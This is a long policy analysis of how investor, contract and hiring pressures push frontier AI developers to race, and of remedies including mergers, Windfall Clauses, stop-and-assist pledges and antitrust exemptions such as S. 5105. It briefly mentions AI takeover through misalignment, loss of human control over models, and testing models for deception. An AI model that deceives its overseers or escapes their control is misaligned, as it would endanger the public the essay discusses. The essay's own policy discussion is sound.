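Anthropic's share price adds a pressure that cash does not relieve. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares already issued, around 16 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. In April, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) put its value at around $380 billion, so it has roughly tripled in seven months. The many new shareholders have paid for growth that has not happened yet, and they could be disappointed by the results they will now see every three months.

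### The contest for researchers

Anthropic employs only about 5,300 people, and thezvi calculates that its yearly revenue is more than $6.6 million per employee. When an important researcher leaves for a rival, the rival gains the work that the first company loses, which helps explain the size of the offers made to such researchers.

In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and Meta's chief technology officer answered that only a few senior people had offers on that scale. Meta was hiring after a disappointing model release that spring, which fits the theory of talent pressure, under which a company that cannot offer researchers the best model to work on has to offer them more money. But this is only one case, and Meta's wealth also made such offers possible.

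Shares are a large part of staff pay. They usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years. While a company is private, staff can seldom sell them except in a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at an agreed price. Caproasia lists a February 2026 report that Anthropic was planning such a sale at a $350 billion valuation. At the November offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff, so the shares employees had kept were worth several times as much.

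A delay that lowered the share price would cut the pay of almost every employee at once, while a rival's shares might be rising. A listing also lets some employees afford to leave. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year, so many employees will be free to sell around May 2027. Those who can then afford to leave may be the people rivals most want to hire.

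Data on staff movement are thin, but the best-known figures show that a company can attract staff without being furthest ahead. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in May 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic was then a much smaller business and made safety a central part of its appeal. The engineers may have moved for the safety work, the models or shares with more room to rise, and the ratios do not distinguish between these motives. The figures also predate Meta's big offers.

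The staff letter is another reason for doubt. If enough researchers want a slower pace, a company that delays a model for good reasons could become a better place to work. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving. Public evidence of researchers quitting because a release had slipped is also hard to find. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts Anthropic's warning that it may fail to keep key staff among the mundane risks, and most companies publish similar warnings.

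### Evidence that money or hiring changed a decision

Direct evidence that investors, shares or staff influence release dates is scarcer than the incentives would suggest. The clearest case of a date shaping safety work is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people inside the company, that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Any claim that investors, a rival's plans or habit set that date is an inference.

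The strongest example of pressure from competition for staff concerns control of a company rather than a particular release. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board gave in. A planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was also in doubt. Nobody knows how many signed for the money, for Altman or for their colleagues, but the board could not use its legal power to overrule its managers once the staff could all leave.

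In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage shows that Anthropic sees the conflict, but not how it resolves it. On thezvi's reading, the prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI.

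Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message in which he wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not bend to business or political pressure. The two positions are hard to reconcile if a rival is moving quickly. The first serious test will come when a model needs months more work and growth is already weak that quarter.

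Some delays have carried no visible penalty. In April, while preparing to list its shares, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too risky for public release, and its valuation later multiplied. This is imperfect evidence, because announcing that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises its power to investors. OpenAI's two-week pause in training in the summer is a clearer example, since its annualized revenue rose 70% that same quarter. But the pause was short, and customers were using models that OpenAI had already finished. OpenAI's fundraising fell short later in the year, but Anthropic was selling more than $80 billion of shares at the time, so the shortfall is weak evidence of whether caution deters investors.

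Withholding a finished model is also different from slowing work on the next one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, makes this point about Anthropic and asks who there would have the authority to stop work on a new model, and whether outsiders would notice. None of the cases above involved a long, voluntary halt to training, the kind of delay investors would mind most.

### Company forms meant to resist investors

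Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must balance their shareholders' interests against a stated public good. This status matters most when somebody offers a great deal of money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Musk offered so much for the company in 2022 that its directors would have failed in their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse such an offer, but they can also accept it, because the law leaves them to weigh the interests and doesn't require caution. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for weighing those interests badly.

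Anthropic has added two further layers of control. Its seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees gain no financial stake from their role, elects a majority of the seven directors. But the trust chooses only three directors outright, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The other shareholders choose three, though the founders can outvote them. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must consent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. On thezvi's reading of the rules, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust by voting together.

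Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say in how it is run. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that buyers have to trust the founders. But this could make it easier to delay a release, because an impatient fund cannot replace the board. The founders, who would make that decision, could still lose money from a delay because they own some of the largest stakes in the company, although they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The employees, who could help the founders overrule the trust, also hold shares.

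Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Any such discount was too small to prevent a 17% rise on the first day of trading. Investors may not expect the company to use the freedom this status gives it.

None of these layers affects the largest bills. Founders can ignore a shareholder who wants faster growth, but no vote can cancel a lease or a contract with Broadcom or Google. Broadcom, Microsoft, AMD and Alphabet sell Anthropic computing power and also bought its shares in the private sale, so they gain as both sellers and shareholders when it expands.

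### Easing the pressures without a merger

The terms of the computing contracts are the most direct place to start. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice from early next year, which would cut the combined cost of the five deals in the table from $103 billion a year to about $66 billion. A developer could ask its other suppliers for a similar right, or for a clause that suspends payments while a regulator or an agreed evaluator requires a pause. Suppliers would charge for this, since they rely on the contracts to borrow money for construction, and Anthropic already pays more per unit for short-term capacity.

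Customer contracts can also reduce the pressure to release quickly. Anthropic has been moving businesses to multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. The company keeps that revenue even if a rival releases a better model, so missing a release does less damage. But these contracts also make it harder for smaller developers to win customers, which increases the reward for being in the lead.

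Disclosure has already done some good. Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in October and filled it in a week later, and outsiders might never have learned the figure without the stock listing. But securities rules cover what matters to investors. Under them, Anthropic disclosed 93 pages of risks but no list of the releases it postponed for safety reasons or the tests it shortened to keep a date. A rule requiring both lists would let investors and competitors see whether delay hurts a company as much as executives fear.

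A pact among developers not to hire one another's researchers would most directly relieve the pressure to compete for them, but antitrust law forbids it. In 2010 the US Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, end such agreements, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle with their engineers. Safety is another reason to keep the ban, because researchers who can leave for a competitor have some power over an employer that cuts corners. A company can act alone instead, for example by letting staff who leave over a safety dispute keep their unvested shares.

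An agreement limited to safety would leave most of these pressures in place. If every developer promised to run the same tests before release, Anthropic would still owe $69.8 billion within the year, investors would still have priced its shares for rapid growth, and a rival could still offer its best people more. The companies would run the tests but rush their other work, and each would have a reason to argue for shorter tests. An agreement on speed would go further, because customers could not leave for a newer model and researchers could not join a company training a larger one. Lease payments would still come due, however, so companies that order 12 to 18 months ahead would need either that much warning or contracts that allow for a slowdown.

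## What a full merger would change, and partial versions of it

An agreement among AI companies leaves each with its own bills, shareholders and rivals to watch. A full merger goes much further, so it is a useful comparison for the lighter remedies. No leading developer is asking for one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists their requests, which include audits, a pause between models, a shared ceiling on capability and a global pact, but no merger.

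### Three designs

In a private merger, one developer buys another, or several put their staff, models and computing power into a new company. Shareholders own the merged company, which continues to sell to customers.

A state-run project would put the work under government ownership. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Supporters of a state-run project mainly cite espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Others want state ownership because they distrust the companies' owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that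 cannot be left to oligarchs.

A public-private consortium lies between the two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies, cloud providers and the US government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would fund the project, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could later sell civilian versions of the technology, as Boeing did when it built the 707 airliner after making bombers.

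Aschenbrenner's case rests on security and the chain of command, since he thinks no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that Western companies would have to coordinate to spend part of their lead on safety, and that ordinary regulation is too slow when the situation changes every week. He presented this mainly as a forecast, with the project under way by 2027 or 2028.

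A consortium could also include several countries, and a country that joined would no longer be an outside rival in the race. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines AGI built by a group of governments. One version is modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global satellite communications network, and treats AGI as commercial infrastructure.

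### What one owner would choose

In the earlier example of two companies and a market worth 100, a single owner of both would expect 100 if both were careful, 95 if one sped up and 90 if both did. Speeding up moves customers from one company to the other, which gains the owner nothing, so the owner would keep both careful. Gan's formula for the hurdle gives the same answer, because with only one company there is no contest for the prize.

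The lead prize returns as soon as one developer stays outside. Suppose the merged company holds 80 of the market and an outside rival holds 20, each fast company still adds a 5% risk of a disaster that ruins both, and a developer that is faster than the other takes some of its customers. The merged company can then expect:

| Customers a faster developer takes | Rival is careful: stay careful / speed up | Rival is fast: stay careful / speed up |
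|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 / 85.5 | 66.5 / 72 |
| 3 | 80 / 78.9 | 73.2 / 72 |

Whatever the rival does, the merged company's better choice is to race if speed moves 10 and to take care if speed moves only 3. Its better choice changes at about 4.2, so a merger can still end the race if the outside rival is too far behind to win many customers.

It is unclear whether a merger would widen that lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that pooling American computing power could put the United States further ahead, leaving more time to pause later. But China might centralize its own developers in response, and a larger organization might be slower and less inventive. A merger would end its members' doubts about one another, but it may increase doubt abroad, because outside rivals would know less about a secret project than about several companies that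 publish and sell their models.

A private merger would leave most of the uncounted risk in place. In the example above, the single owner chose care only because speed brought in no new money. If fast development raised the whole market from 100 to 120, the owner would expect 108 at a 10% risk of disaster and would speed up. If a disaster did 1,000 of damage to everyone else, the public's expected loss would be 100, while the owner's expected gain would be 8. A government owner ought to count that damage, but its officials may give more weight to military advantage or the next election.

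A merged company would inherit all its members' computing contracts, but it could earn the money to pay for them without rushing its next release, because its customers would have no newer domestic model to switch to. It could also train one new model instead of several, and use the spare capacity or rent it out. Under state ownership, taxpayers would have to buy the companies and then pay for the computing contracts. Anthropic's offer price and the valuation OpenAI is now seeking add up to about $2.35 trillion.

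Bidding for researchers would stop if the country had only one employer for them. Aschenbrenner's project would go further, with strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Researchers would lose the leverage that a competing employer gives them, and some would probably refuse to join.

### Pressure inside a single project

Forethought notes that teams within a merged project may still compete with each other. If a project runs three model teams and gives the next training run to whichever shows the best results, each team benefits from being ahead. A director can reduce this competition by having the teams share credit and computing power, which no one can order separate companies to do. The director can also increase it, since setting teams against each other is a familiar way to get quick results.

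Contractors would bring commercial pressure back into a merged project. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA in January 1986 not to launch Challenger in very cold weather. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. The commission that investigated concluded that Thiokol's managers had wanted to accommodate a major customer. NASA was also trying to keep to a launch schedule, even though it had no domestic rival.

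Governments also set deadlines for political reasons. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, with Japan as the remaining enemy. President Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and the scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July, the day before the meeting opened. An AGI project could be just as hard to stop. Forethought argues that if a government justifies the merger by the need to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment becomes politically harder, even if the merged project has a bigger lead.

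Aschenbrenner imagines that safety measurements look ambiguous and the people in charge are considering a three-month delay. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants a government chain of command because he thinks it would take the decision seriously, but that does not make it likely to choose the delay.

### The costs of having only one

With only one developer, it is harder to tell whether a result is normal. Competitors examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible and employ people who can recognise bad practice elsewhere. When Anthropic and Meta reported incidents like OpenAI's, the public learned that the problem was not limited to one company. An evaluator embedded in a merged project would have no similar project to compare its findings with.

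A full merger would also lower some risks and raise others. Fewer companies building dangerous systems means fewer chances for one of them to go wrong, and having a second careful developer doesn't protect against a catastrophe that hits everyone, whoever causes it. But if the merged project adopts a mistaken safety method, nobody else will be using a different one that might expose the mistake. On security, a single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks.

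Forethought is very uncertain but thinks centralization is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no domestic rival able to expose misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems to others, and closer ties to the government. These conditions could make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but these would be policy choices, which a powerful project could drop more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

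Aschenbrenner answers that courts, laws and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. Both sides have a point, because the choice is partly between abuses by a president and abuses by a chief executive. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control and ownership altogether. It says people demand them with every major technology, always with the same argument.

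The case for a merger depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Forethought puts the probability of an AI takeover through misalignment below 10%. In Gan's example, a race brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, and acting as one industry cuts it to 6%. Someone who believed Gan's numbers could accept a lot of concentrated power in exchange for that reduction. At Forethought's level of risk, a merger would bring much less benefit, especially if regulation can slow separate companies.

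A merger may also come too late. Aschenbrenner thought it would take a couple of years of warning to secure the work, brief officials and build a functioning merged laboratory. US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so combining the two leaders would invite a challenge unless Congress intervened. Microsoft took 21 months to complete its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, which was not its main rival, and Gan's race lasts only 18 months. Companies might also speed up during the talks, because the owner of a stronger model would get a larger share of the merged company.

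### Stopping to help the leader

Partial versions of a merger are meant to share the prize while the companies stay separate. In the two-company example, suppose a company that ends up with more than 50 must pay part of the excess to the other. A company that speeds up alone gains 30. At a 5% risk, it would have to pay at least 27.4 of that, or 91%, before being careful became the better choice. The same payment would be enough to keep a careful company from speeding up against a fast rival.

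OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and help a careful rival is an early attempt of this kind. Under its 2018 charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. A leading company that believed the pledge could slow down without fear of OpenAI overtaking it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53% if one of three companies drops out. But giving the leader the dropout's researchers and computing power would offset some of that reduction unless the leader used them for safety.

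The pledge has several gaps. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful and has the right values. The charter does not guarantee a payment for helping, so the company that stops competing may lose nearly everything. It is also unclear whether the pledge would hold if the leader paused, because the leader's chance of success within two years might then fall below one half and OpenAI could start competing again.

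By contrast, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. A company can follow both this policy and stop-and-assist, because stop-and-assist applies to careful rivals and this policy to careless ones. But a developer that considers its rivals careless will never have to stop and assist, which gives it an incentive to see them that way.

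### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, AI companies promise to give good causes much of any extremely large profits they make in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether it would also make companies more careful. They added it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the most capable team cuts safety to stay ahead of the second most capable.

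The effect depends on how much the companies value the causes. A company that doesn't care about them gains nothing when a rival gives its winnings away, so it still has reason to race. If all the companies value them, losing is less bad for each of them, because a large part of the prize goes to those causes whoever wins.

Suppose, for example, that the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is one half, so each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose each company values a donated dollar at 70 cents. A pledge to donate 68% of the prize makes full safety the leader's best choice. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.80, although it gives away most of its winnings. Its closest rival's expected payoff rises from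 0.20 to 0.64.

Bova and colleagues first consider companies that can sign the clause before any of them knows who is ahead. In their main case there are two companies, enmity is one half, and capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety. The average chance of disaster without a clause is 23%, and both companies would benefit from pledging the entire windfall if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With five companies, the formulas give a 45% chance of disaster without a clause, and companies would benefit from the same pledge if they valued a donated dollar at 33 cents or more. So companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous, and they may sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

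The paper's claim that companies would rarely want to withdraw later needs qualifying. In the main case, a leader that has pledged everything and values a donated dollar at 60 cents is certain of a payoff of 0.6. Without the clause, it would expect more than that whenever its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens 72% of the time. In 56% of all cases, the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully careful anyway, so withdrawing would cost good causes money but add no danger. In the remaining 16%, its lead is smaller and withdrawing would make a disaster more likely. The companies might prevent that by agreeing on a smaller pledge, which Bova and colleagues find is often easier to negotiate once everyone's position is known.

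Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The model's clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one outside rival can block it. Someone must also enforce it against a winner that may have become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Much of the clause's appeal was that huge profits seemed remote, so a promise to give them away cost little. Anthropic's new shareholders have already paid for the hope of such profits, so a pledge to give them away would lower the value of their shares.

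Washington is also discussing government ownership as a way to share the gains from AI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI has discussed a 5% stake, while a source said that Anthropic had held no such talks. Trump pointed to the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. A 5% stake would leave the other owners with 95% of the reward for leading, and it would give the government a financial interest in the company's growth but little say over its speed.

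Companies could share the technology instead of the money. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models built with a tenth of the effective computing power. A company that fell behind could then buy most of what it needed to catch up, so it would lose less by being careful. Gan similarly finds that companies stop racing if they publish every advance immediately, but a rule that covered only older models would leave part of the reward for leading. Each sale would also spread powerful models more widely, which raises the risk of theft and misuse that a merger is supposed to reduce.

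## Antitrust law and permission to agree on safety

If OpenAI acted on its pledge to stop competing and help a careful rival, and the rival accepted, the two companies would have an agreement that one of them will produce less. That could break US antitrust law, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). The same law covers any promise between separate AI companies, from sharing information about hackers to capping the size of their models.

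### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate it, even if its rivals then independently delay theirs.

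Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or limit output are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. Defendants often win under the rule of reason, but they usually lose a per se case once the plaintiff proves that the agreement existed.

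A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could therefore find it illegal per se. A court might instead apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it made an exception because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI companies would have difficulty making that argument, because each can build a model without the others.

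Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against members competing on price, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Without finding that the engineers were wrong about safety, the Court held that courts applying the rule of reason may consider only how an agreement affects competition, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. Only Congress can decide that competition is too dangerous in a particular industry.

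Safety can still count in a company's favor under antitrust law when customers want it. Companies that work out together how to measure data leaks, for example, can argue that they are improving the product and helping buyers choose. They cannot make the same argument about preventing a catastrophe that would hit everyone, because customers have little reason to pay for protection against it. This makes catastrophic risk the hardest kind to weigh under antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because most of the people at risk are not parties to any sale, but a company's lawyers cannot rely on that until a court has decided it.

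### From threat data to limits on computing power

The legal risk rises as an agreement moves from facts about attackers towards decisions about products.

| Agreement | Example | What each company gives up | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Accounts that a foreign developer uses to copy a model | Almost nothing it competes on | Lawful if prices, costs and plans stay out of it |
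| Joint testing | Two companies test each other's models for deception | Some secrecy | Rule of reason, with more risk for unreleased models |
| Common protocols | An open standard for tests before release | Some freedom to test differently | Rule of reason, with more risk if the standard shuts out a competitor |
| Release timing | Every company gives the government 90 days with a new model | The chance to release first | Possibly illegal per se |
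| Limits on computing power | A shared cap on the size of training runs | The chance to build a better product | Most likely to be illegal per se |

Sharing threat data should be an easy case for antitrust law. Several US companies say that Chinese developers copy their models through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, so a shared list of fraudulent accounts would help all of them.

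The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already shares some of this information. But its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports the testimony, attributes this caution to antitrust law. However, its authors work through a group that helped develop a bill on the subject, and companies also have ordinary reasons to keep secrets from each other, so it is unclear how much the law itself deters them. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

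OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Testing an unreleased model also shows a competitor what is coming and roughly when, which is the kind of information cartels exchange. The companies could reduce the risk by having a third party test both models and report only the safety results.

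Common protocols raise a different concern, because a safety standard can keep a competitor out of the market. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit brought new members to a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association and narrowly defeated a proposal to approve plastic conduit, which they had called a fire hazard. A plastic conduit maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. An AI testing standard that only a company with billions of dollars could meet would raise the same concern.

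Agreements on release timing are harder to defend. Just Security gives the example of the government's voluntary review of new models, for which an executive order proposed 30 days. Several companies might allow more time if their rivals did the same, but a promise among them to wait could look like a limit on output. An agreement to offer powerful models only to trusted customers at first raises the same problem. One company acting alone would achieve little, because Chinese developers could distill whichever comparable model came out first.

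The legally riskiest agreements are those on the pace of development itself, such as a cap on computing power or on the use of AI to improve AI. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court would see a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company keeps its own timetable. Felstead finds that the risk also varies among versions of the pausing scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Voluntary pauses under public pressure carry little risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Features such as notification, inspection and penalties would make a pause work, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove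 an agreement.

### What each kind of protection covers

Companies can seek legal protection from several places. The most important consideration is whether that protection also stops lawsuits by customers, competitors and state governments.

| Protection | What it covers | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to petition | Asking the government together for a law or rule | Cannot punish it | Cannot sue over it |
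| Business review letter | One plan that the companies describe in advance | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue | Can still sue |
| Agency guidance | The kinds of conduct the agencies describe | Likely to follow it, but can withdraw it | Can still sue, though a court may find it persuasive |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, but no limits on output | Must argue under the rule of reason | Must argue under the rule of reason, often for lower damages |
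| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress writes into it | Must respect it | Must respect it |

The right to petition is the strongest of these and the least used in the AI debate. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that hurt truckers. All the frontier developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a rule that slows them all. But the right does not cover a private agreement to slow down while Congress considers the request. In 1990 the Court ruled that lawyers in Washington, DC, had acted illegally by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though the city had agreed to pay more.

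A business review letter is the Justice Department's answer to a company that describes a plan and asks whether the department would sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the department, issues similar advisory opinions. Both procedures often take months, which is too slow for dealing with a newly found security flaw, but companies planning to cap next year's training runs could wait for an answer.

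Agency guidance is quicker to use because it already exists when a question comes up. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Congress still passed an exemption for such sharing in 2015. Just Security treats the exemption as proof that guidance was not enough, because guidance could not stop private or state lawsuits.

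The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does apply to private lawsuits. It guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, rather than the usual triple. Suppose that 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreement between the companies made their subscriptions worth 10% less for a year. The loss is $24 each, or $240 million in total. A court would normally triple that to $720 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay the whole amount. Under the Act, damages could stay at $240 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help with joint testing but not with a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is public, temporary and open to review.

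Congress can also remove the antitrust problem by requiring the slowdown itself, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with each other. Another statutory route is the Defense Production Act, under which the government can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense.

### Senate bill 5105

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the most developed exemption for AI on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or S. 5105, would protect companies that share information and help each other deal with a listed risk, or that agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. The listed risks include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and AI that improves itself in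 a way that could lead to one of the other dangers.

The second kind of conduct goes well beyond anything the 2015 cybersecurity law protects, because it includes the agreements at the bottom of the table above. The July bill also goes further than an earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta offered in June. That draft protected the exchange of information to coordinate strategies for delay, while the July bill protects the agreement to delay.

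In return, companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows other purposes to play no more than an insubstantial part. Before any joint delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the limits they plan. The exemption would be a defense in court, so the companies would have to prove they met these conditions. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because a pause by American companies might give a reckless developer time to catch up.

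These conditions have gaps. The companies must notify the department but don't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay. The notices stay secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn of an agreement. The sponsors say that price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts would remain illegal, but in the bill's text that list applies only to information sharing. The safeguards for an agreement to delay are the notice and the exclusive-purpose test, which price-fixing would presumably fail.

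The exemption would apply to lawsuits by private plaintiffs as well as the government, but it would not prevent anyone from filing them. If a subscriber sued, the companies might have to go through much of the case before proving their defense. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise against a pause even after the bill became law.

Google supports the bill, as does Encode AI, an advocacy group whose co-director Sunny Gandhi told Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) that companies able to coordinate safely "lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good argument for trying it, because cooperation should increase if antitrust law is the obstacle, and if cooperation does not increase, something else was holding the companies back. The House version had nine co-sponsors from both parties when it was introduced, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act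 of 2026* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

### The agencies and the subscribers' lawsuit

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and in July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress.

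Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the frontier developers. One of the main assurances in those guidelines was a safety zone for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, which two market leaders would exceed. ICLE, a law and economics research center that wants the zone back, notes that the zone never covered agreements that were illegal per se. New guidelines would have to address AI safety directly and set out which kinds of pause the agencies would judge under the rule of reason.

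Current and former enforcers mostly oppose an exemption, according to statements Mondaq collected in September. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, wrote that existing laws cover dangerous products and do not exempt AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division until late 2024, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

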